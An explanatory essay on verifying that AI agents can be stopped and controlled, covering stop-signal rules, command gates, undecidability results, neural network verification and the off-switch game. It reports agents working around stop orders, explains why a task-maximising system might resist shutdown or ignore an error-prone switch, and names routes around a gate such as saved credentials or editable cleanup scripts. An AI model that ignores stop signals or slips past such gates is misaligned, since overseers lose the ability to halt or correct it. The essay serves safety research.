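# Verifying that AI systems are controllable before deployment, and balancing development with safety research

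## What it means to verify that an AI system is controllable

Verifying that an AI system is controllable means producing evidence, before anyone relies on the system, that people will be able to stop, correct and limit it while it runs. Regulators have long expected comparable evidence from the makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors. It is harder to get for AI systems because developers do not write their behaviour line by line. This evidence also matters more than it used to, because companies now let AI systems work for hours on real computers with little supervision. Gathering it takes time, so people disagree about how much of this work should happen while capabilities advance, and whether developers should ever delay advances until it is done.

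### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the code

A programmer can make an ordinary program stop on command by writing a line that checks for the command and a line that ends the program. Another programmer can find both lines and check them. A modern AI model has no such lines. Its developers start with a network, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable values called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, a training program feeds in text, has the network predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward outputs that human raters prefer or that solve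 a set problem. Any tendency the model has to follow instructions, including an instruction to stop, comes from this training.

Whether a trained model halts on request depends on its weights. The code that runs it is short and would be nearly the same either way. Researchers have found patterns inside networks that correspond to particular concepts, but nobody has a general method for predicting from the weights how a model will respond to a new input. So developers learn about a model mainly by running it, which only shows them how it responds to the inputs they thought to try.

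An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Most agents run in a loop. An ordinary program, called the scaffold, gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, and the scaffold treats part of it as a command, such as to open a file or run a test. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the record, and repeats the process. People can read the scaffold's code but not the model's weights, so anyone who promises that an agent will stop has to specify whether the scaffold or the model stops it.

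### Controllability and alignment

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define an AI system as controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when no signal is present. For example, an engineer might be supervising a coding agent that is moving a company's customer records to a new database. The engineer could interrupt the agent by halting the move, override it by ordering it to keep an old table it planned to delete, redirect it by sending it to repair a failing test instead, or constrain it by barring it from the payroll system for the rest of the job. Without the usefulness condition, a system that nobody ever switches on would count as perfectly controllable.

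The same researchers derive five properties from the definition. Higher-priority signals must override the task (authority). A stop must come in time and also close off other routes to the same end, such as handing the work to another agent (interruptibility). Control must be enforced during use, because training alone would only encourage it (runtime enforceability), and people must be able to inspect afterwards what happened (auditability). Control must also last (persistence), which is the hardest property to maintain over long tasks. An agent that halts but resumes the job forty steps later, because the order to stop has dropped out of its working record, was interruptible for a while but lacks persistence.

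Alignment, which is distinct from controllability, means making a system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. A system can have either property without the other. A well-aligned agent with no working stop channel might do good work for months, then misread one task, and nobody could halt it. A badly aligned agent with a reliable off switch would be controllable, although there would be little reason to run it.

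Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes what a system does by default, whereas controllability concerns what people can still do when the default turns out to be wrong. They are answering the objection that developers intend their agents to stop when told, so an agent that carries on is simply misaligned and better alignment will fix it. Their distinction seems right for controls outside the model, but it is less convincing when the control is a message that the model reads and obeys. Obeying that message is another trained behaviour, so the safeguard against a failure of alignment would itself be part of alignment.

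### The stop-signal example

One example of an exact requirement is a rule for how a coding agent responds to a stop signal. If an operator sends the signal at time *s*, any action the agent takes at a later time *t* must be on a short list of shutdown steps, or an authorised person must have given permission to resume between *s* and *t*. The list might allow the agent to finish writing a file that is already open, save its log, close its connections and report how far it got. A task counts as a failure if the agent breaks the rule even once. The target is at most one failure in a million tasks in which someone sends the signal.

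A specification is a precise statement of how a system is required to behave. Verification means giving evidence or proof that the system meets the specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people need. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, phrase these as the questions "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" They illustrate the difference with a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet this requirement by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so the specification should have required a clean floor instead.

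The stop-signal rule also has gaps. It covers only what the agent does after time *s*, so it allows a long job that the agent started earlier on another machine to keep running after the stop. Halting halfway through a database move may leave the records in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. The rule also sets no limit on how long the permitted shutdown steps may take. An agent could have all of these faults and still pass verification. A proof also can't establish whether the rule is the right one because, as Russell and colleagues point out, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. They add, as people who verify software often do, that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code.

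They also give the general form of a verification result: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here ψ is the stop rule. The assumptions φ would include that the signal reaches the agent, that an outsider cannot forge the permission to resume, and that the agent runs only on machines the operator can reach. A verified agent can still fail to do what people want, either because ψ described it poorly or because φ is false when the agent runs.

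### Cutting the process and relying on the model

One way for an operator to stop an agent is to cut it off. The operating system ends the agent's process, and an administrator withdraws its passwords and closes its network connection. None of these steps depends on what the model would have done next. They rely on ordinary software, which people can read, test and, in some cases, prove correct. However, the agent can't finish writing any file it has open, and ending its process doesn't stop jobs it has already started elsewhere.

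The other way is to send the model a stop signal as text in its input. If the model complies, it winds up the work and stops issuing commands. This allows a more orderly stop, since the model can judge which half-finished step is dangerous to abandon. But the evidence that it will comply comes from training and trials, and Li and colleagues report that agents often treated such signals as "conversational preferences", which they acknowledged and then worked around.

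There is also a theoretical reason not to take compliance for granted. Russell and colleagues restate the argument that a system which picks whatever actions best complete its task has a natural subgoal of avoiding anything that would prevent completion, including being switched off. Researchers call a system without this tendency corrigible. The argument concerns idealised agents, and how closely a trained language model resembles one is an open question. The argument therefore gives little indication of how often compliance will fail.

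In practice, a designer would combine the two: send the message, allow the model half a minute for the shutdown steps, then end the process. A permission gate can go further. In the architecture that Li and colleagues sketch, a separate control layer passes or blocks each of the agent's commands before it runs. After a stop signal, this layer could allow only the commands on the shutdown list. Verification would then depend much less on the model's weights and more on software that people can read, but it would require the strong assumption that every action the agent can take goes through the gate.

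### How the demand for verification arose

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in a December 1959 lecture, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He pointed to a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it. He concluded that such machines were already beyond their makers' complete control. He was most troubled by human slowness, because although people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, they might do so only long after it had finished its task, too late for their criticism to prevent anything. He therefore argued that understanding "should in general develop pari passu with the performance of the machine", meaning at an equal pace.

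Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough for control, because people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no feedback about their body's position. The stop-signal example is limited in this way, since its rule applies only once somebody sends the signal. Wiener wrote that where people cannot interfere in time, they must make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire". He was asking for what is now called validation, not for proof or a halt.

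Fifty-five years later the demand became a research programme. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose central sentence reads "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, records that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January 2015. The letter called for research and set no conditions on building or selling anything. Its signatories came to include the founders of DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, which suggests that it posed little threat to anyone's plans.

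The article by Russell and colleagues that accompanied the letter divided the work into four fields. Verification meant proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity meant avoiding unwanted behaviour in a system that meets its formal requirements. Security covered manipulation by unauthorised parties. Control addressed the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Requiring developers to verify control before deployment combines two fields that the article lists separately, and is a stronger demand than anything in the article.

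*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, warned that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. It also set a condition on development, a stage earlier than release: powerful systems should be built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter borrows this phrase from criminal law and gives no failure rate or test for it. A footnote cites a much weaker international principle, that AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety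 risk". A coding agent that fails to stop once in ten thousand tasks might meet the footnote's standard but not the letter's.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures. In Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate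 safety measures. The release also cites a poll that the institute published, in which 64% of Americans held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Here the condition itself includes the word "controllably" but doesn't define it. The test is whether scientists agree, which is only an indirect measure of evidence. Scientists could agree that a system is controllable because it meets a poor specification, or keep disagreeing about a system that meets a good one.

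### The argument for doing the research in parallel

Behind all four documents is a case for studying control while capabilities grow. It has several premises, and they differ in strength.

*People cannot undo some failures.* Li and colleagues note that once agents can run code, move money or operate physical equipment, the consequences of a mistake may be "difficult or impossible to reverse". If every failure were reversible, developers could release a system, watch for problems and fix them, as they do with most software. A coding agent that keeps running for thirty seconds after the stop signal does no harm if it is editing a scratch copy, but if it is deleting the only copy of the customer records, improving the agent later won't restore them. Few people dispute that such failures exist, though people disagree about how large the worst could be. The premise requires only that, for some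 failures, it is too late to learn from the first occurrence.

*Control is harder to add afterwards.* Russell and colleagues observe that formal verification is often difficult to apply to physical systems, especially those designed without verification in mind. They also suggest that if containing AI systems in general proves too hard, designing a system and its container together may work better. These are tentative engineering judgements with no measurements behind them, and the coding agent example supports them more for changes to a system's architecture than for adding an off switch. A company can fairly quickly add a command that kills the process to an existing agent. Sending every action through one gate is much harder once customers have built their own systems around an agent with direct access. Replacing the model with one that can be proved to respond correctly to a signal is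 harder still.

Methods take time to mature. In 2015 Russell and colleagues wrote that much remained to be done before anyone could be highly confident that a learning agent would come to satisfy its design criteria in realistic settings. In 2026 Li and colleagues still present their control architecture as a design target, with no complete implementation. The delay has more than one possible explanation. One is that the systems to test did not yet exist, since nobody in 2015 had a language-model coding agent on which to try a stop signal. If some methods can mature only when researchers can test them on the systems themselves, research done far in advance will be partly misdirected, while research that waits until the systems are in wide use will come after the first irreversible failures. This is the best reason to do safety research in "parallel" with development, which is close to what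 Wiener asked for.

The last premise is that very capable systems are likely enough to arrive to justify this effort. Russell and colleagues compare the effort to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance is not negligible. Agents already work on company databases, so this argument is hardly needed for ordinary control failures, but it still matters for superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer pays out after a fire, while a research programme may produce nothing. It also justifies only a modest premium. A pause or prohibition would require giving up far more, so its supporters need a further argument about the harms and benefits of delay.

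## What mathematical proof can establish

A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought to test. Some researchers therefore want proof before they will trust a powerful system. Others cite theorems about the limits of computation to argue that such proof is impossible in principle. The theorems are correct, but they rule out less than people often think.

### Why no program can check every program

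In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Deciding this is called the halting problem. Suppose such a decider existed. A programmer could then use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program, checks whether that program would finish when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would finish exactly when it does not finish, which is a contradiction, so the decider cannot exist.

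In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever output the number 7. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

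The proof, as given in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), turns any such checker into a decider for the halting problem. Let *q* be a program that has the property, and assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks it. (Otherwise, choose a *q* that lacks the property, and the two cases below swap.) To find out whether program *x* halts on input *w*, write a new program that first runs *x* on *w* and then, if that run ends, behaves exactly like *q*. If *x* halts, the new program has the property. If *x* runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. A checker that can classify the new program can therefore determine whether *x* halts on *w*.

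Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this construction to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary calculation in isolation and then takes a step that harms people. The program does harm if and only if the calculation halts, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm anyone. A container that blocks exactly the harmful programs would need such a procedure, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable". The same argument applies to the stop rule. If the harmful step is deleting a customer table after the stop signal, no checker can sort all possible agents into those that obey the rule and those that break it.

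To get from all programs to one superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that the machine can simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They know that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as software for scheduling trains, but think a machine with such restrictions would be useless against epidemics or climate change. They also allow that approximate methods might reduce the error rate in spotting harmful machines to something "arbitrarily small, yet positive". This is a large concession, because few engineers expect an error rate of zero, and the stop-signal target of one failure in a million tasks already accepts a positive rate. In the 2016 preprint of the same article, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee and are right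 to feel fairly safe. They doubted only that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, co-wrote the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), which lists "unverifiability" as a corollary of Rice's theorem and applies the term to mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy analysed the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution there would also handle everything easier. He concluded that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that where human extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

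Yampolskiy also has an argument that does not depend on computability. A passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that exercise would benefit them. The more judgement the car uses, the less the passenger controls it, and Yampolskiy infers that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. The trade-off is real and is why the stop rule permits some shutdown steps, but it does not prove that having both is impossible. A car that always pulls onto the shoulder within thirty seconds would satisfy most passengers and regulators.

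### What the theorem leaves open

The Cambridge centre CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is entirely predictable. Designers can also write larger programs with verification in mind, using only constructions they know how to reason about.

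A checker can be useful even on programs it has never seen, provided that it may decline to give a verdict. If it passes only programs that come with a valid proof of safety and rejects the rest, it will never pass an unsafe one. Rice's theorem guarantees that it will also reject some safe programs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem of this kind for gatekeepers of AI agents. Such errors are tolerable for safety because they sacrifice only usefulness. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the alignment of an arbitrary model is undecidable, but note that people can build an endless supply of provably aligned systems from operations they have already proved sound. They want the architecture to guarantee alignment and to include a constraint that forces the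 system to reach an end state in a finite number of steps.

CSER also suggested that designers could build an AI system that never runs arbitrary subroutines. That suits some systems, but not a coding agent, which writes and runs new programs. There is no general way to predict whether a program the agent has written will ever finish, but an operating system can stop it after ten minutes without analyzing what it was computing. Much of controllability does not depend on the kind of prediction that Rice's theorem limits.

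The theorem also has little bearing on a neural network by itself. To produce one fragment of text, a language model performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and then stops. Questions about a single pass are therefore decidable in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to answer them.

### Bounding the output of a small network

A verifier for neural networks takes a network *f*, a set of allowed inputs *X* and a property ψ, and tries to prove that ψ holds of *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. Because *X* usually contains infinitely many points, the verifier can't check them one at a time, so it works with ranges of numbers instead.

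Consider a toy network that decides whether an agent should carry on. It has two inputs, the strength of the stop signal *s* and the urgency of the task *u*, both between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The units compute

*a* = ReLU(*u* − *s* + 0.5) and *b* = ReLU(2*s* + *u* − 1),

and the output is the score *a* − *b*. The agent carries on if the score is above zero. With no stop signal the score is *u* + 0.5, so the agent works normally. The property to prove is that whenever *s* is at least 0.8, the score is at most zero, however urgent the task.

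Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, pushes the input ranges through the network one layer at a time. An output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their maximum and those with negative weights are at their minimum. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the upper bound for a whole layer as *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*, where *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds on the layer's inputs, *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ hold its positive and negative weights, and *b* is a constant. For the toy network, *u* − *s* + 0.5 is largest when *u* = 1 and *s* = 0.8, which gives 0.7, and smallest when *u* = 0 and *s* = 1, which gives −0.5. After the ReLU, *a* lies between 0 and 0.7. The same steps put the toy network's *b* between 0.6 and 2, so the score is at most 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

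That bound is above zero, so the method has failed to prove the property. It has not found a violation either. The true maximum of the score is −0.6, and the bound is too loose because it pairs the largest *a* with the smallest *b*. No input produces both, since *a* is large only when the task is urgent and urgency raises *b* as well. The remedy is to cut the range of urgency in half and repeat the calculation on each part:

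| | Urgency 0 to 1 | Urgency 0 to 0.5 | Urgency 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.7 |
| *b* | 0.6 to 2 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 2 |
| Score | −2 to 0.1 | −1.5 to −0.4 | −2 to −0.4 |

The score stays below zero in both halves, which together cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete. No amount of sampling could have given the same assurance, because sampling always leaves some inputs untested.

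Better methods need fewer cuts. One family, known as CROWN, bounds the output by linear expressions in the original inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. In the toy network, wherever *a* is positive, the score equals 1.5 − 3*s* and does not depend on urgency. The leading tools combine bounds of this kind with repeated splitting, a method called branch and bound. A common approach is to split on whether a given ReLU is active or outputs zero, so *n* undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In their experiments, plain intervals deteriorated quickly with depth. Replacing tighter bounds with intervals in parts of a network barely changed the result for a two-layer network but shifted the bounds by more than 700 for a six-layer one.

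### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or producing an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

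The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties to be proved about it concern small changes to one picture, from a single altered pixel up to slight changes in all 150,528 pixel values. The vision transformers, whose architecture is closest to that of a language model, had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to verify them. A frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights is more than a thousand times larger than the image classifier and more than a million times larger than those transformers.

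Most of these properties state that a classifier's answer won't change if the input changes slightly, which is quite different from controllability. The problems closest to controllability come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network receives only five numbers describing the aircraft's situation, which makes it feasible to write properties that restrict the advice it may give in particular situations.

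Another set of problems tests whether a verifier can prove that a network classifies sentences correctly. Its designers used a language model to turn sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and trained a network of about 4,000 weights to classify the lists. One task was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, they drew a box around the numbers for several of its paraphrases, and the verifier had to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. Somebody could build a detector for stop orders the same way, but the proof would cover only points inside the box, and the next way an engineer phrases "stop" might fall outside it. Where it falls depends on the language model, and nobody has proved anything about that model.

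The competition also shows that a verdict of "proved" is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner, 94 for the tool that came fourth and 955 for an early prototype. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a verdict can be wrong when a case is very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the property. The organisers don't yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, but they hope to eventually.

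For language models, the computation needed for verification grows with the length of the input as well as the number of weights. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a model with a vocabulary of *V* fragments has about *Vⁿ* possible inputs of length *n*, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments and a message of 1,000 fragments, the number of inputs is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. A verifier that has access to the model's internals can do better in favourable cases, but not necessarily in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which implies that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Neither these worst-case results nor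 Rice's theorem rules out a proof for one particular model, but no one has such a proof for a frontier model, and current training does nothing to make one likely.

### Putting the proof outside the network

If the network is too complicated to reason about, a designer can try to prove something about the system around it. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general version of this approach, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, showing that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

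In the notation that Russell and colleagues used for verification results, the world model supplies the assumptions φ and the specification supplies the requirement ψ. For the coding agent, the world model would describe the machines the agent can reach, the jobs running on them and the ways the agent can start new ones. A good world model would show that the stop rule doesn't cover jobs launched before the signal, which a proof about the agent alone would miss. The plan allows a probabilistic guarantee, such as a target of one failure in a million, but the probability is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

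In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a stricter approach based on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. It would run on "provably compliant hardware", which executes code only after checking its proof. They extend the idea from computers to drones, DNA synthesisers and the factories that make AI chips. People could then safely run code written by an advanced AI system, even if it were too complicated for anyone to follow, because no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem.

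The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for general mathematics that is about 300 lines of Python. People can inspect a program that short, so they don't need to trust the system that found the proof, or even know its goals.

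They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they think are too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) explains the proposal with an analogy to rockets. If a brilliant researcher discovers a new algorithm for flying a rocket to a space station, the researcher doesn't need to be at the controls, because they can write the algorithm down and others can verify it. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned as ordinary code. This matters because whatever a network cannot export is lost under the proposal. Much of a coding agent's value comes from making sensible guesses about ambiguous requests and badly documented codebases, and so far nobody has turned that skill into a conventional program that people can verify.

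### Cheaper proofs and the cost of specifications

For a long time the best objection to such schemes was the labour involved. Programmers built an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties, but Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". AI systems are now taking over that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models turn a formal specification into a program and a proof that the program meets it. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires the result to be a valid string of zeros and ones whose value equals the sum of the inputs. The model writes the function and the proof, and a proof checker checks them. If the checker rejects the attempt, the model gets the error messages and tries again. On most tasks each model had five attempts.

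Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Rust with the verification tool Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the author has to construct the proof more explicitly. The benchmark's mix of tasks differs between languages, so the gaps don't reflect only the difficulty of the languages. Bursuc and colleagues report that success on an easier task, adding missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% is the share solved by at least one of the models tested, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same experiment. The best single model reached about 89%, still a large improvement.

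These figures date from September 2025, and models have become much better at machine-checked proof since, so the present rates are probably higher. Verification tools are also getting easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to build the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition in two months. Their program settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. The effort that proof requires is therefore becoming a weak reason to leave critical software unverified.

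The specification itself can be wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of their translated specifications, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others came from originals that did not capture what their writers meant. The researchers also had to screen submissions for tricks, such as a command that tells the checker to accept a step without proof. A stronger prover does not fix a bad specification and may worsen the problem, since a system that searches harder is more likely to find a trivial program that meets the letter of the requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications, with AI help. If proving becomes nearly effortless, writing specifications will be most of the remaining work.

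### Proofs about the physical world

The world model has the same difficulty, and the sceptics' case is strong here. Proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out whole classes of design error in the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the parachute or the Martian wind. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can prove that the car will not crash.

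Tegmark and Omohundro propose, among other things, that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. Such a proof would need a mathematical account of which sequences harm people, which requires predicting how an unfamiliar virus behaves in a human body over months or years. Biologists have nothing close to this. Even with a perfect theory, the predictions would have to start from measurements of the particular bodies involved. The buyer of a machine would also have to establish that its circuits match those in the proof, which means physical inspection and some trust in whoever carries it out. AI could speed up the science, but if it takes a superintelligence to build the models, the proof will not be available until after the system it was supposed to make safe has been built.

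Defenders of mathematical proof reply that engineers can design systems whose important properties are easy to prove, so they don't need to verify the world as it stands, just as they don't need to verify arbitrary programs. Physicists have well-tested equations for practically everything that happens on Earth, and each branch of engineering has simplified models that work within known margins. The need for proof is also changing, because software that was safe enough against human attackers may not be safe enough against AI systems that search for flaws around the clock.

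Mathematical proof can establish some properties of a system but not others. A good designer can make it provable that nobody can log in without a valid credential, because that depends only on the computer's own states. Whether a program will ever cause damage anywhere depends on everything it might touch. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, and no specification can list bugs that nobody has found. Proof is therefore much better suited to securing chips, cryptography and control software against hostile AI than to showing that an AI system's effects on the world will be good. The properties needed to stop an agent are mostly, though not entirely, provable.

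### The gate and the model

Suppose every command from the coding agent has to pass through a gate, as in the architecture Li and colleagues sketch. The gate is a short program that stores only its mode, which is either "running" or "stopped". A stop signal sets the mode to "stopped", and a valid permission to resume sets it to "running". The gate lets a command through if the mode is "running" or the command is on the shutdown list, and otherwise discards it.

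The claim to prove is that after a stop signal, the gate lets through only commands on the list until somebody gives valid permission. The signal sets the mode to "stopped". Until valid permission comes, the next event can only be another stop signal or a command. Neither changes the mode, and in this mode a command passes only if it is on the list. By induction, the claim holds for any number of events before permission is given. A proof assistant could check this argument in a moment, and current models could write both the gate and the proof.

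The proof makes no assumptions about which commands the model outputs or how it chooses them. The result therefore holds for a model of any size, including one that ignores the stop signal and tries every command it can generate. This avoids most of the difficulty of verifying neural networks.

The difficulty returns in part through the proof's assumptions. The agent must have no route around the gate, such as a saved password that it can use from another machine. A command that passed the gate just before the shutdown signal may still be running just after it, so the operating system must also suspend unfinished work, and the proof must cover the part of the operating system that does this. If the shutdown list includes "run the clean-up script" and the agent can edit that script, the gate will pass a program that might do anything, and by Rice's theorem no filter can reliably separate the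 harmless scripts from the rest. The list should therefore contain only fixed operations, such as "close this connection", whose code people have verified separately.

If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out failures. The failure rate an operator sees is therefore the rate at which those assumptions fail, for example because a network cable is faulty, a signing key is stolen or an administrator gives the agent direct access. Engineers have to estimate that rate from experience, as they do for other equipment.

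No comparable argument exists to prove that the model itself will comply with an order to stop. Such a proof would have to define every message that counts as an order to stop, in any wording and at any point in a long task, and then bound how a model with hundreds of billions of weights behaves in response to each one. Current methods can do neither. The gate lets an operator halt the agent even if the model doesn't comply, but an orderly halt still depends on the model's compliance. Evidence of that compliance has to come from observing what models do when people tell them to stop.

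## Whether AI agents stop and stay within limits when told

When an agent keeps going after an order to stop, it may have misunderstood the order, or it may have understood and not complied. Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding, but it is a weaker defence if training has given the agent a reason to keep going. Theorists have worked out when an agent would have such a reason. Experimenters have measured how often agents keep going, but in many of their tests they can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the order or chose not to comply.

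### When an agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game between a robot and a human to study the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off. The robot is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, so it places no value on its own survival.

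Suppose a coding agent wants to delete an old table and believes the deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always knows whether the deletion is a good idea, deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the bad cases. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

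Deferring helps only if the human's decision reflects information the agent lacks. If the switch went off at random, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. Real supervisors fall between random and always right. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, blocking a good deletion or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. This exceeds 2, the value of acting without deferring, only while *e* is below 0.4. With an error rate of 0.1, deferring is worth 5. At 0.5, the human's choice is no better than chance, deferring is worth 1, and the agent does better by ignoring the switch.

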